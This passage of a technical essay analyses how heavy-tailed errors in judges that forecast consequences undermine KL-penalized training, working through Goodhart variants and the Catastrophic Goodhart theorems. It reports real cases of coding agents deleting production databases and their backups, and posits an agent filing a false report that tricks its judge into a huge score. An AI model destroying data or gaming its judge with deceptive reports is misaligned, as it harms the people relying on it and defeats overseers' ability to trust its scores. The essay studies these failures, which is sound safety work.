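# Heavy-tailed judge errors and the drift toward catastrophic actions a judge misses

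## Judges of consequences and the two errors they make

A consequence judge is a person or model that scores an action by forecasting its consequences. Developers train AI systems on these scores when carrying out every action for real would be slow, expensive or dangerous. Training then makes high-scoring actions more common, which helps only to the extent that the forecasts are right. Developers usually guard against wrong forecasts with a penalty that keeps the trained system statistically close to the original. Whether that penalty helps depends on how often the judge makes enormous errors and whether those errors show up in the score.

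Consider a coding agent that has to move a company's customer database to a new server. It can back the database up first, which takes half an hour, or it can skip the backup and start at once. A language model serves as the judge: it reads the planned commands, forecasts the result and returns a number. Ninety-nine times in a hundred the move goes through, and the backup would have been a waste of half an hour. The hundredth time, the move destroys the data. With a backup, the company spends five hours restoring it. Without one, it loses something like 50,000 hours of staff time, or a year's work for twenty-five people. (The figures are illustrative.)

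Accidents of this sort do happen. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the firm's cloud provider. It also erased the backups, which were on the same storage volume, and the newest surviving copy was three months old. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes a similar case, in which an agent ran a "destroy" command on the infrastructure of two websites. The command wiped 2.5 years of records, along with the snapshots the owner had counted on as backups, but Amazon's support staff helped restore the data within about a day. Neither report mentions a consequence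 judge, but the two cases show how ordinary a destructive action can look beforehand and how much the damage from nearly the same mistake can vary.

Some vocabulary. The system in training is the *policy*, written $\pi$: for present purposes it is nothing more than a set of probabilities, one for each action it might take or text it might produce in a given situation. The *base policy*, $\pi_0$, is the same model before this training. The judge's score is the *proxy reward*, $U$, and it is what training maximizes. *True utility*, $V$, is how good the real consequences are, averaged over what could really happen. The *judge error* is the difference,

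$$X = U - V,$$

which is large and positive when the judge is far too favourable.

Some training pipelines already use judges like this. In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) train agents that write machine-learning code. Running each candidate program takes its own sandbox and GPU time, so a language model instead reads the task and the program and predicts the result, and the predicted score serves as the reward. Training ran three to four times faster. They write the predicted score as the true score plus a bias, which survives averaging, plus noise that averages out to zero; the bias and the noise together are $X$. They still run about a tenth of the groups of programs to correct the predictions for the rest. In *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026), a model predicts the reward directly, before the action runs, without simulating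 the outcome. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) separate the forecaster from the scorer. A language model simulates what happens after a chatbot gives advice, and an evaluator sees that simulated outcome before rating the chatbot.

### The penalty, and what β does

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}.$$

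The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one, averaged over what the *trained* policy does. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed and infinite if the trained policy ever does something the base policy never would.

The standard recipe subtracts this quantity from the reward, with a weight $\beta$, so that training looks for the policy that maximizes

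$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0).$$

On a finite set of outputs this problem has an exact answer, which Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, use to reinterpret the whole procedure:

$$\pi^*(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(a)\,\exp\!\big(U(a)/\beta\big).$$

The best policy, $\pi^*$, is found by multiplying the base probability of each output by $\exp(U/\beta)$ and dividing by a constant $Z$ so that the probabilities sum to one. We can check that it is the best by substituting $\pi^*$ into the definition of KL divergence, which lets us write the objective as $\beta\log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$.

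$V$ appears nowhere in that formula. The optimum depends on the base policy, the score and $\beta$, and on nothing else.

$\beta$ sets how much extra score the policy must gain to justify each nat of drift from the base policy. A smaller $\beta$ lets smaller differences in score justify drift, so it means stronger optimization. Suppose the judge scores the move with a backup at 10 and the move without one at 10.5, because skipping the backup saves half an hour, and suppose the base policy skips it 5% of the time. With these scores fixed, the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ skips the backup 8% of the time, at a divergence of less than a hundredth of a nat. At $\beta = 0.1$ it skips the backup 89% of the time, and the divergence is 2.3 nats. At $\beta = 0.05$ it almost always skips the backup.

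Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or spreads it over several that tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and it would happen even with a perfect reward. They also note that the network may be unable to express the ideal distribution with any setting of its weights, so real training only approximates it. Training moves toward the distribution the formula gives, but a given run may stop well short of it.

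### Heavy and light tails

How bad can an error get, and how often? The tail function $\bar F(x)$ gives the probability that a quantity exceeds $x$. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, whose theorems concern what a KL penalty can do about heavy-tailed scores, use the standard definition. A distribution is heavy-tailed if

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,\bar F(x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0.$$

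The factor $e^{tx}$ grows exponentially for any $t > 0$. If it eventually overwhelms the shrinking of $\bar F$ however small $t$ is, then extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential. Distributions without this property are light-tailed, including the normal and exponential distributions.

The best-known heavy tails are power laws, in which $\bar F(x)$ falls roughly like $1/x^\alpha$. The exponent $\alpha$ is the tail index, and a smaller index means a heavier tail. Here is a normal distribution next to a power law with $\alpha = 2$, scaled so that the two agree at 3 standard deviations of the normal:

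| Chance of exceeding | Normal | Power law, $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 741 | 1 in 741 |
| 6 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 2,960 |
| 10 | 1 in $10^{23}$ | 1 in 8,230 |
| 30 | 1 in $10^{197}$ | 1 in 74,100 |

Up to the first row, someone with a few hundred observations would struggle to tell the two distributions apart by counting extreme values. By the third row, a busy system would encounter a value that extreme within an afternoon under the power law, but effectively never under the other distribution. Doubling the threshold under this power law divides the chance of exceeding it by four, however far out one starts.

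The lognormal distribution, in which the variable's logarithm is normal, is heavy-tailed like a power law, but the average of every power of the variable is finite. With a power law, some of these averages can be infinite. Chen and Wang (2024) state in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* that for the Pareto distribution, the simplest power law, the average of the $n$-th power is infinite exactly when $\alpha \le n$. So at $\alpha = 2$ the mean is finite but the variance is infinite. At $\alpha = 1$ or below, the mean is infinite too, and the average of past observations never converges, because sooner or later one new observation outweighs all the earlier ones.

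Strictly speaking, none of this can apply to a language model with a limited context window. Such a model has a finite number of possible outputs, so some output gets the highest score, and a quantity with a maximum cannot have a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues address this in a footnote by treating an error as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over the range it covers. Insurance losses are also bounded, because the world contains a finite amount of money, but Chen and Wang argue that models with infinite means often fit loss data better and that cutting the tail off by hand can give misleading results. Below, "heavy-tailed" means effectively heavy-tailed in Kwa and colleagues' sense. A proof that lets a threshold go to infinity therefore applies to a real system only up to the point where the heavy-tailed distribution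 stops fitting well.

### The same error with two different scores

Split the value of an action into a benefit and a harm. Write $b$ for the benefit, $h$ for the real harm and $\hat h$ for the harm that the judge forecasts, and assume for simplicity that the judge gets the benefit right:

$$V = b - h, \qquad U = b - \hat h, \qquad X = U - V = h - \hat h.$$

The benefit cancels, and the judge's error is the real harm $h$ minus the forecast harm $\hat h$. This difference can be huge either because $h$ is huge and the judge did not predict it, or because $\hat h$ is hugely negative, meaning the judge forecasts an enormous gain that will never arrive.

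In the database example, a successful move is worth 10 hours of staff time, or 10.5 if nobody waits for a backup. The agent might instead move nothing and file a false report whose wording happens to convince the judge that the company is about to save 500 hours.

| Action | $b$ | $\hat h$ | $h$ | $U$ | $V$ | $X$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back up, then move | 10 | 0 | 0.05 | 10 | 9.95 | 0.05 |
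| Skip the backup | 10.5 | 0 | 500 | 10.5 | −489.5 | 500 |
| File the false report | 0 | −500 | 0 | 500 | 0 | 500 |

(The 500 in the second row is a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing 50,000 hours.)

The last two rows have exactly the same judge error. The false report is an *overrated action* because the judge scores it extremely high and it produces nothing of matching value. Skipping the backup is a *missed harm*, an action that does severe damage but gets an ordinary score. Anyone who sorts the agent's actions by score and reads the top ten will find the false report but not the missed harm, which sits in the middle of the ranking, half a point above the sensible choice.

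The two errors also differ in their real-world consequences. An overrated action may hurt nobody. The false report is worthless, but the company still has its data. When a judge misses a harm, the action is harmful by definition.

When a judge's overrating is heavy-tailed, the long tail appears in the scores $U$, where anyone who collects enough of them has a chance of noticing it. When the harms a judge misses are heavy-tailed, the long tail is in the real losses. It enters $V$ with a minus sign and $X$ with a plus sign, so it cancels in the sum $U = V + X$, and the scores can follow a bell curve with no long tail.

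Kwa and colleagues treat a light-tailed reward as a strong sign that the error is light-tailed too. They add in a footnote that $U$ could be light-tailed while $X$ and $V$ are both heavy-tailed, but they call this unusual and do not expect it in practice. Their assumption may be fair for the reward models they had in mind, which learn from people's preferences between texts. It looks much less safe for a judge of consequences, because the heavy tails of $X$ and $V$ cancel automatically whenever the forecast leaves the harm out.

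Judges that forecast consequences also overrate actions. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tests this in Diplomacy, a board game in which all players' orders take effect at once. An agent samples several candidate moves, a language model predicts the board after each one, and the agent plays the move with the best predicted result. When the model predicts without the other players' orders, the predicted gain of the chosen move keeps growing as the agent considers more candidates, but the actual gain does not. The overrating here is modest, and the result does not show whether the error is heavy-tailed.

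### How a disaster gets an ordinary score

A judge can miss a harm because it lacks information. In the PocketOS case, the agent generated an explanation afterwards in which it attributed its mistake to a guess that deleting a test volume would not affect the production system. A judge that read the same command and made the same guess would have forecast no harm, and only better information can prevent that error. But a judge can also forecast the harm as a possibility and still return an ordinary score because of how it converts the forecast into a number.

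One way is to use a bounded scale. Liang and colleagues collect satisfaction ratings on a five-point scale, and Yang and colleagues use scores from 0 to 1. At the bottom of any such scale, very different disasters get the same score. Even the International Nuclear Event Scale, which was designed to grade disasters, stops at 7. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, calculate that the Fukushima accident of 2011 would need a level between 10 and 11 for the scale to be consistent with the financial damage.

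A judge whose scale has a floor can still flag a disaster it expects to happen, because it gives the action the lowest score. But the scale understates disasters that are unlikely. Suppose a judge scoring from 1 to 9 gives an action a 99% chance of an outcome worth 9 and a 1% chance of losing the whole database, which it can score no lower than 1. The average score is 8.92. The risk of losing the database lowers the score by only 0.08, and a mildly irritating log message could lower it more. On the unbounded scale in hours, the expected loss from the same 1% chance is fifty times the action's benefit.

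Bounding the score therefore trades one error for the other. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the failure their theorems describe, since no action can then score extremely high. They illustrate the drawback with a trading agent, which has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account if its profits and losses are squeezed into a fixed interval. On a scale from 1 to 9, the false report can no longer score 500, but the lost database can never count for more than eight points.

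The other way is to report only the most likely outcome, or something close to it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, ask a language model to predict how much a proposed change to a training recipe would help, and instruct it to return the *median*, the value that the result is equally likely to land above or below. For skipping the backup, the median outcome is a successful move, whether the unlucky case loses 50,000 hours or 50 million, because the median doesn't depend on how large the losses below it are. A judge that knew the same facts but reported the average would put the harm at 500 hours.

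The median is a sensible choice for these researchers' purpose. They want to pick promising experiments, and a bad pick at worst wastes some computing time. Their judge does this job well. When it had records of earlier experiments in the same environment, its rankings of untried changes had an average correlation of 0.77 with the real rankings, up from 0.51 without the records. But a high rank correlation on typical results is no evidence about rare ones, because a judge could have the same correlation and still miss every harm that occurs once in a hundred runs.

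A language model that grades text usually assigns a probability to every possible score, and common practice is to keep only the most probable one (the mode). *TrustJudge* (2025) proves that this loses information, since two responses with quite different probabilities can get the same score even when their averages differ. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared the mode with the average on collections of paired answers for which human preferences were available. The average was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. They also found that asking the judge to explain itself before scoring narrows the spread of its probabilities. When GPT-4o scored answers one at a time on the larger collection, the standard deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. After that much narrowing, the average and the mode nearly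 agree, and a small probability that the model first gave to a bad score may disappear before the average is computed.

The same paper tries a pessimistic rule that takes the first percentile of the distribution, so that even a 1% chance of a low score lowers the result. It often beat the median. With Llama 3.1 8B as judge on one of the test sets, its accuracy was 79.2%, compared with 73.9% for the median. This is encouraging, but the task was to guess which of two answers people prefer, and none of the answers could destroy anything. The rule would also miss a disaster with a one-in-a-thousand chance, because an outcome that rare falls below the first percentile and doesn't change the score.

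### How heavy the tails of real losses are

All this would matter less if real losses were themselves light-tailed, since the harms a judge missed would then seldom be much worse than the typical one. For many kinds of disaster they are not. Chen and Wang collect published estimates of the tail index:

| Kind of loss | Tail index $\alpha$ |
|---|---|
| Earthquakes | 0.6 to 1.5 |
| Some wind catastrophes | about 0.7 |
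| Wildfire suppression costs, Alberta | about 0.85 |
| Nuclear power accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Operational losses in banking, eight business lines | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| Cyber risk | 0.6 to 0.7 |

Most of these are below 1, where the fitted model has no finite mean. The table calls for some caution, because the review deliberately collects cases where infinite-mean models are useful, and some of the estimates are imprecise. Six of the eight banking figures are below 1, but only two by a statistically significant margin. Ordinary returns on financial assets are also heavy-tailed, but they have a finite mean. The table still supports the claim that heavy-tailed losses are common across unrelated kinds of disaster.

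Nuclear accident costs have such a tail. Wheatley and colleagues estimated the dollar cost of 174 accidents between 1946 and 2014, and Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60% of the total. For accidents after 1980, they estimate $\alpha$ at about 0.55. An observer who had studied every accident up to the day before Fukushima would have seen less than half of the damage in the full record.

Nuclear engineers also use a consequence judge, probabilistic safety analysis, which lists the ways a plant could fail and assigns each a probability and an amount of damage. According to *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012), such analysis predicts losses with a finite mean and variance, while the accident record points to a tail so heavy that neither exists. In the notation above, the forecast harm $\hat h$ had a much lighter tail than the real harm $h$, even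 though the profession takes disasters seriously. Wheatley and colleagues report that specialists in the method consider this comparison unfair, because most such analyses cover only normal operation or failures that begin inside the plant. That may well be a fair defense of the method, but anyone who relies on the forecast still gets a score that omits harms outside its scope.

Some losses do have light tails. Wheatley and colleagues find that the distribution of damage from nuclear accidents *before* 1980 falls off exponentially. Among accidents that cost at least 20 million dollars, the median cost was higher in those years than later (283 million dollars against 77 million), but the largest accidents were much less extreme. The finding rests on 44 accidents and is open to dispute. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* uses an older record and reports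 the same power-law tail in all five of the periods it examines, starting in 1957. A clearer example is a task designed so that its losses have a limit. In the simulated shop where Liang and colleagues train their chatbot, the worst thing that can happen to a customer is to buy a product that lacks a required feature. This harm always counts as −1, so the losses have no tail however often a judge misses it.

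A coding agent with access to live systems is not in that position. None of the indices above measures the damage that AI agents do, and two deleted databases are too few to estimate such an index. The closest match in the table is probably cyber risk, at 0.6 to 0.7, since an agent with broad permissions can break many of the same things an intruder can.

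## Extremal Goodhart and the part played by tails

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who warned in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when used for control. Training makes a judge's score the target. How much true utility remains depends largely on the tails of the judge's error and on whether the actions the judge overrates are also worse.

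In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four kinds of failure, which Garrabrant first proposed in a 2017 forum post. In *regressional* Goodhart, selecting outcomes with a high proxy also favors those where the proxy happens to err upward. In *extremal* Goodhart, the search for a high proxy leads into a region where the proxy no longer relates to the goal as it did in ordinary cases. In *causal* Goodhart, someone raises the proxy through an intervention that alters or bypasses the causal path between proxy and goal. In *adversarial* Goodhart, another agent with different goals exploits the selection on the proxy.

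### Regressional and extremal failure

Height predicts skill at basketball. A randomly chosen man of 2.13 meters would probably play well, but regressional Goodhart means he would not play as well as his height alone suggests, because height is only part of what makes a good player. Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, stood 2.72 meters and needed leg braces to walk. His case illustrates extremal Goodhart, because at his height being taller made a person worse at basketball.

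Manheim and Garrabrant model regressional Goodhart with a proxy that equals the goal plus normally distributed noise. A very high proxy value then overstates the goal, but the goal still rises with the proxy, so the highest-scoring option is still expected to be the best. They consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that including it makes the definition of Goodhart's law very broad.

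Extremal Goodhart comes in two kinds. In *model insufficiency*, a simple rule is fitted to ordinary cases, and the terms it leaves out are small in those cases but large in extreme ones. In a *change in regime*, the rule is correct for ordinary cases, but the system behaves differently in extreme ones. An example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for.

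El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, simulate an extremal failure in which the proxy is a forecast of consequences. A program recommends content to a user for 100 rounds, and whatever the user consumes pulls their tastes toward it. The forecast gets the user's original taste right but underestimates this pull. Across 100,000 candidate programs, forecast and true satisfaction have a correlation of 0.8, so anyone who tested this judge on typical programs would have thought it worked well. But the program with the highest forecast, 61,099, reaches a true satisfaction of only 986, while the best program reaches 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the example suggestive rather than compelling, which seems right for a toy model with one wrong parameter.

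### Keeping only the high scorers

The simplest model of optimization draws outcomes from the base policy and keeps only those whose score reaches a threshold $t$. With $U = V + X$ as before, we want to know what happens to

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid X + V \ge t]$$

as $t$ rises. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this could describe an agent that picks at random among acceptable actions. Training by reinforcement learning is a different procedure, a caveat that also appears in the forum essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, where an earlier version of the argument appeared. In the discussion under the essay, one of its writers defends the model as a reasonable default. He cites experiments on learned reward models in which reinforcement learning and plain selection gained and then lost true utility at the same relative rate.

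Let $V$ be standard normal, so that the base policy's outcomes have an average true utility of 0. For outcomes that score exactly $t$, there is then a convenient formula, in which $f_U$ is the probability density of the score:

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = t] = -\frac{d}{dt}\ln f_U(t).$$

(This follows from integration by parts, because the normal density $\varphi$ satisfies $v\varphi(v) = -\varphi'(v)$.) The formula means that the average true utility at a high score $t$ equals the proportional rate at which scores become rarer as $t$ increases. If the error $X$ is also standard normal and independent of $V$, then $\ln f_U(t)$ is $-t^2/4$ plus a constant, and the average true utility is $t/2$, so each extra point of score adds half a point of true utility on average, however high the score.

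Now give $X$ a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. Its density looks like a bell curve in the middle but falls like $1/x^4$ far out, which makes it a power law with tail index 3. The density of the score then also falls like $1/t^4$, and the average true utility is roughly $4/t$. It *shrinks* as the score grows:

| Score $t$ | Average $V$, normal error | Average $V$, Student-t error |
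|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.04 |

The right-hand column peaks at about 1.0, near a score of 3.3. About one outcome in thirty scores higher than that, so the turning point is not far out in the tail. The Student-t error's larger variance, 3 instead of 1, doesn't cause the downturn, because normal error with a variance of 3 would give $t/4$, which is 25 at a score of 100.

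The difference comes from how a large sum is most likely to arise. Under normal distributions, a score of 100 most likely combines 50 points of value with 50 of error, because that is about $e^{2500}$ times more probable than a single term reaching 100. Under the power law, it most likely combines an ordinary $V$ with an error of about 100.

The forum essay treats this as regressional Goodhart, because the error has the same distribution at every value of $V$ and selection merely picks up more of it. That is right about the mechanism, but the result can look extremal. Someone who measured how value varies with score below a score of 3 would find a rising line, but that line bends down at higher scores. A heavy tail can therefore produce an apparent change in regime when nothing in the world has changed.

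### Theorems 5 and 6

Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues generalizes the right-hand column. Let $X$ and $V$ be independent, and assume that

- $V$ has a finite mean;
- $X$ is *subexponential*, which means that for two independent copies of it, $\Pr(X_1 + X_2 > x)\,/\,\Pr(X > x) \to 2$ as $x \to \infty$;
- the upper tail of $V$ is lighter than that of $X$ by more than a factor of $t$, so that $t^p \bar F_V(t)/\bar F_X(t) \to 0$ for some $p > 1$.

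Then

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V \mid X + V \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V].$$

The more strictly we select on the score, the closer the average true utility gets to what the base policy had all along.

Subexponentiality is slightly stronger than having a heavy tail. Power laws and lognormal distributions both have it. The 2 in the definition comes from the probability that at least one of two copies exceeds $x$ on its own, which is about $2\Pr(X > x)$. If the sum exceeds $x$ no more often than that, then a large sum almost always contains one extreme term and one ordinary one. For normal variables the ratio goes to infinity instead, because a large sum usually comes from two moderately large terms.

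The proof applies this idea to $X + V$. Among the outcomes that clear the threshold, the density of $V$ is the original density multiplied by a weight, up to a constant:

$$Q_t(v) = \frac{\bar F_X(t - v)}{\bar F_X(t)}.$$

The weight measures how much more likely the error is to make up the rest of the score when $v$ has already supplied part of it. With a threshold of 10 and normal error, an outcome worth 2 is about 80 million times more likely to clear the threshold than an outcome worth 0. With the Student-t error it is 1.9 times more likely, and at a threshold of 100 only 1.06 times. As $t$ grows, the Student-t weight becomes flat over any fixed range of $v$, and a flat weight leaves the distribution of $V$ unchanged.

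That covers ordinary values of $V$, between $-h$ and $h$ for some bound $h$ that grows slowly with $t$. Kwa and colleagues must also show that the remaining values do not shift the average. Very negative values are already rare, and they need an even larger error to reach the threshold. Between $h$ and $t - h$, $V$ and the error would both have to be fairly large, and subexponentiality makes the probability of that negligible. Above $t - h$, true utility reaches the threshold with little or no error, so the third condition is needed. Outcomes with $V$ near $t$ each count for about $t$ in the average, so they must be rarer than errors of that size by more than a factor of $t$.

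Theorem 6 covers the opposite case. Let $X$ and $V$ be independent again, let $V$ have a finite mean and no upper bound, and let the error's tail satisfy

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{\bar F_X(t+1)}{\bar F_X(t)} = 0.$$

Then $\mathbb{E}[V \mid X + V \ge t]$ goes to infinity. The condition means that, as errors get larger, each further unit of error becomes vanishingly rare relative to the one before. To prove the result, we fix any level $c$ and compare outcomes with $V$ below $c$ to outcomes with $V$ above $c + 1$. The lower-value outcomes need at least one more unit of error to reach the threshold, so among outcomes that reach it, their share relative to the higher-value ones vanishes as $t$ grows. This holds for every $c$, so the average grows without bound.

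The condition is stricter than light-tailedness. Exponential error is light-tailed, but each additional unit of error is rarer by the same factor, so neither theorem applies. The formula for normal $V$ shows that in this boundary case, where the error falls off like $e^{-\lambda x}$, the average true utility levels off at $\lambda$ as selection increases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a similar plateau for a $V$ distributed uniformly between 0 and 1.

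The limit results don't show how soon the decline begins. Kwa and colleagues simulated drawing $N$ outcomes and keeping the one with the highest score, with $N$ from 1 to 65,536 and a hundred trials at each setting. They gave $V$ twice the standard deviation of $X$, so that score and true utility have a correlation of about 0.89 in ordinary samples, except when the error follows a Lévy distribution, which has infinite variance. With normal error, true utility rose throughout. With lognormal or Student-t error, it rose at first and in five of six cases began to fall at an $N$ of about 100 to 1,000. In the sixth case, where $V$ also had a fairly heavy tail, it peaked at a much larger $N$. With Lévy error, selection never noticeably raised true utility. A few hundred samples per question is a realistic amount of optimization, so these failures can occur well before $t$ approaches infinity.

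### The meaning of "catastrophic"

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* calls a result catastrophic when $V$ is no better than if nobody had optimized at all, because all the effort has gone into increasing the error. The word is misleading, since no disaster needs to occur.

In fact nothing *can* get worse than the starting point in this model, as long as error and true utility are independent. The essay sets this as an exercise, and the proof is short. Fix the error at some value $x$. Clearing the threshold then means $V \ge t - x$, and cutting off the low values of a variable can't lower its average. Since this is true for every $x$, it is true on average:

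$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid X + V \ge t] \ge \mathbb{E}[V].$$

Under independence, the worst case is a policy no better than the base policy. If people already consider the base policy safe to use, that outcome only wastes money.

A great deal therefore depends on whether independence is plausible. One commenter on the essay asked when it would realistically arise. The reply was that some features of a plan raise its rating and make it better, while others, such as sophisticated words or an optimistic tone, raise the rating without improving the plan. The very largest errors would come from features like rhetoric, or a trick that gets the rater to type a huge number into the box, and these need not affect $V$ much. The false report in the database example fits this description, since its persuasive wording is unrelated to the state of the data. But according to the essay, independence will probably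 fail in practice, because more complicated plans tend to have larger effects and to be harder to evaluate.

It fails completely for missed harms, because the harm that the judge leaves out makes the error large and the action bad at once.

### What dependence can do

Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the guarantee of Theorem 6 fails even though the error is light-tailed and unbiased at every value of $V$. Let $V$ be standard normal. When $V$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, let $X$ be normal with mean 0 and variance 4; otherwise let $X$ be exactly 0, so that the judge rates very good and very bad outcomes perfectly. A score of 20 then requires either a true utility of 20, which is twenty standard deviations above the mean, or a mediocre outcome with an error of about ten standard deviations. The second is vastly more likely, so almost everything that scores above a high threshold is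 mediocre.

The paper gives the limit of $\mathbb{E}[V \mid X + V \ge t]$ as 0, as does the forum discussion (hedged with "I think"), but the limit is 1. Normal tails fall so fast that nearly all the outcomes from the noisy band that pass a high threshold come from the top of the band, where the smallest error is enough to reach it. The paper's argument survives the correction because true utility still stays bounded. If the error had variance 4 at every value of $V$, true utility would grow without limit, at a fifth of the score. Making the judge more accurate on the best outcomes prevents this growth, because those outcomes no longer get the overestimates they would need to compete with outcomes in the noisy band.

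The result is worse if we move the noisy band. Suppose the judge errs only on outcomes with $V$ between $-3$ and $-2$, which are about 2% of what the base policy produces. At a threshold of 6, more than 99% of the outcomes that pass come from this band, and their average true utility is about $-2.2$. As the threshold rises, this average approaches $-2$, compared with 0 for the base policy. Optimization therefore lowers true utility here, even though the judge's error is unbiased and has no heavy tail.

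El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the average true utility goes to minus infinity as selection tightens, even though the error has mean zero and the same variance at every value of $V$. In this case, $V$ is never positive, and worse values are exponentially rarer. The error follows a power law whose tail thickens as $V$ gets worse, with a density exponent of 5 at $V = 0$, 4.5 at $V = -1$, and 4.1 at $V = -9$. Very high scores therefore come mostly from ever worse outcomes, where the error's tail is thickest. A test that checked only the judge's bias and variance, separately for good and bad actions, would not detect the problem.

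### Weak, strong and benign Goodhart's law

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also measure the correlation between score and true utility within the top fraction of scores. They call Goodhart's law weak when this correlation falls to about zero, and strong when it turns negative, so that further selection lowers true utility. They find only a very weak version when the variables are independent and normal, because the correlation fades extremely slowly. They find the strong version when $V$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law. In that case, as selection tightens, true utility rises, peaks, and then drops back to its unoptimized average.

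Their explanation for the negative correlation is that, under a power law, the larger an error has to be, the more it tends to exceed the required size. A worthless outcome needs a larger error than a good one to clear the same threshold, so when it does clear the threshold, it tends to do so by a wider margin. Among the outcomes that clear it, the highest scores therefore belong disproportionately to the worst ones.

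From this case they derive a rough rule for when to stop. If score and true utility have an overall correlation of $\rho$, selecting a fraction smaller than about $\sqrt{\rho^{-2} - 1}$ can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, the rule allows selecting roughly the top half but no smaller fraction. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule assumes a bounded $V$ and a power-law error, and it is much too pessimistic when those assumptions don't hold. For example, with normal variables and a correlation of 0.9, the top 1% is far better than the top half.

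For lognormal error, their numerical calculations show true utility rising, falling and then rising again to a new high. They could not prove this and warn that the calculations may be unreliable. Theorem 5 does imply that true utility must eventually return to its ordinary average, whatever it does before then, because a lognormal error is subexponential and a bounded $V$ has no tail.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption and put the behaviour of true utility itself at the centre. In doing so they change what the words mean:

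| Term | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | (not defined) | Correlation stays positive, $V$ goes to its maximum |
| Benign | (not defined) | Correlation goes to zero, $V$ still goes to its maximum |
| Weak | Correlation near zero | $V$ stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Correlation negative | $V$ goes to its minimum |

A power-law error with independent, bounded $V$ counts as strong under the 2024 definition but only as weak under the 2025 one, because true utility returns to its average rather than falling to its minimum. Kwa and colleagues call the same outcome catastrophic.

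The first case that Majka and El-Mhamdi work out has jointly normal $V$ and $X$, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$. For high thresholds,

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U > m] \approx \frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\, m.$$

They assume that true utility varies more than the error ($a > b$), which makes the coefficient positive. True utility then grows without limit while its correlation with the score fades, which is their benign case. They conclude that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both tails are light.

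That conclusion depends on the assumption about variances. With a covariance of $-1.5$, if $V$ has variance 4 and $X$ has variance 1, the coefficient is 1.25 and true utility rises faster than the score. If the variances are swapped, the coefficient is $-0.25$, so every extra point of score lowers true utility by a quarter of a point, without limit. This meets the paper's definition of strong Goodhart, even though no variable involved has a tail heavier than a bell curve's.

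The other case has a heavy-tailed error. True utility $V$ follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so its minimum is 0, and the error depends on it in such a way that large errors occur mainly when $V$ is small. Taken by itself, the error is a power law with density exponent $b$, starting at some smallest value $\eta$. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U > m] \approx \left(\frac{\eta}{m}\right)^{b-1}.$$

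True utility falls to its minimum, and it falls faster when the tail is *lighter* (a larger $b$). With $\eta = 1$ and a threshold of 10, average true utility is 0.01 for an exponent of 3 and 0.0001 for an exponent of 5.

This reverses the usual lesson about tails because of how the construction ties the two variables together. Given $V = v$, the quantity $(X/\eta)^{b-1}$ exceeds 1 by an exponentially distributed amount with mean $1/v$. An error of 10 is therefore likely only if $v$ is around $10^{-2}$ when $b = 3$, and around $10^{-4}$ when $b = 5$. A lighter tail makes an error of 10 rarer, and in this construction rarer errors require worse outcomes. Nobody has shown that real judges err like this, but the example rules out the general claim that making a judge's errors lighter-tailed always helps.

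### If true utility is heavy-tailed as well

In most cases discussed so far, true utility has a lighter tail than the error. In an online discussion of the work by Kwa and colleagues, one reader asked why the error should have the heavier tail. He expected both to be extremely heavy-tailed, to about the same degree.

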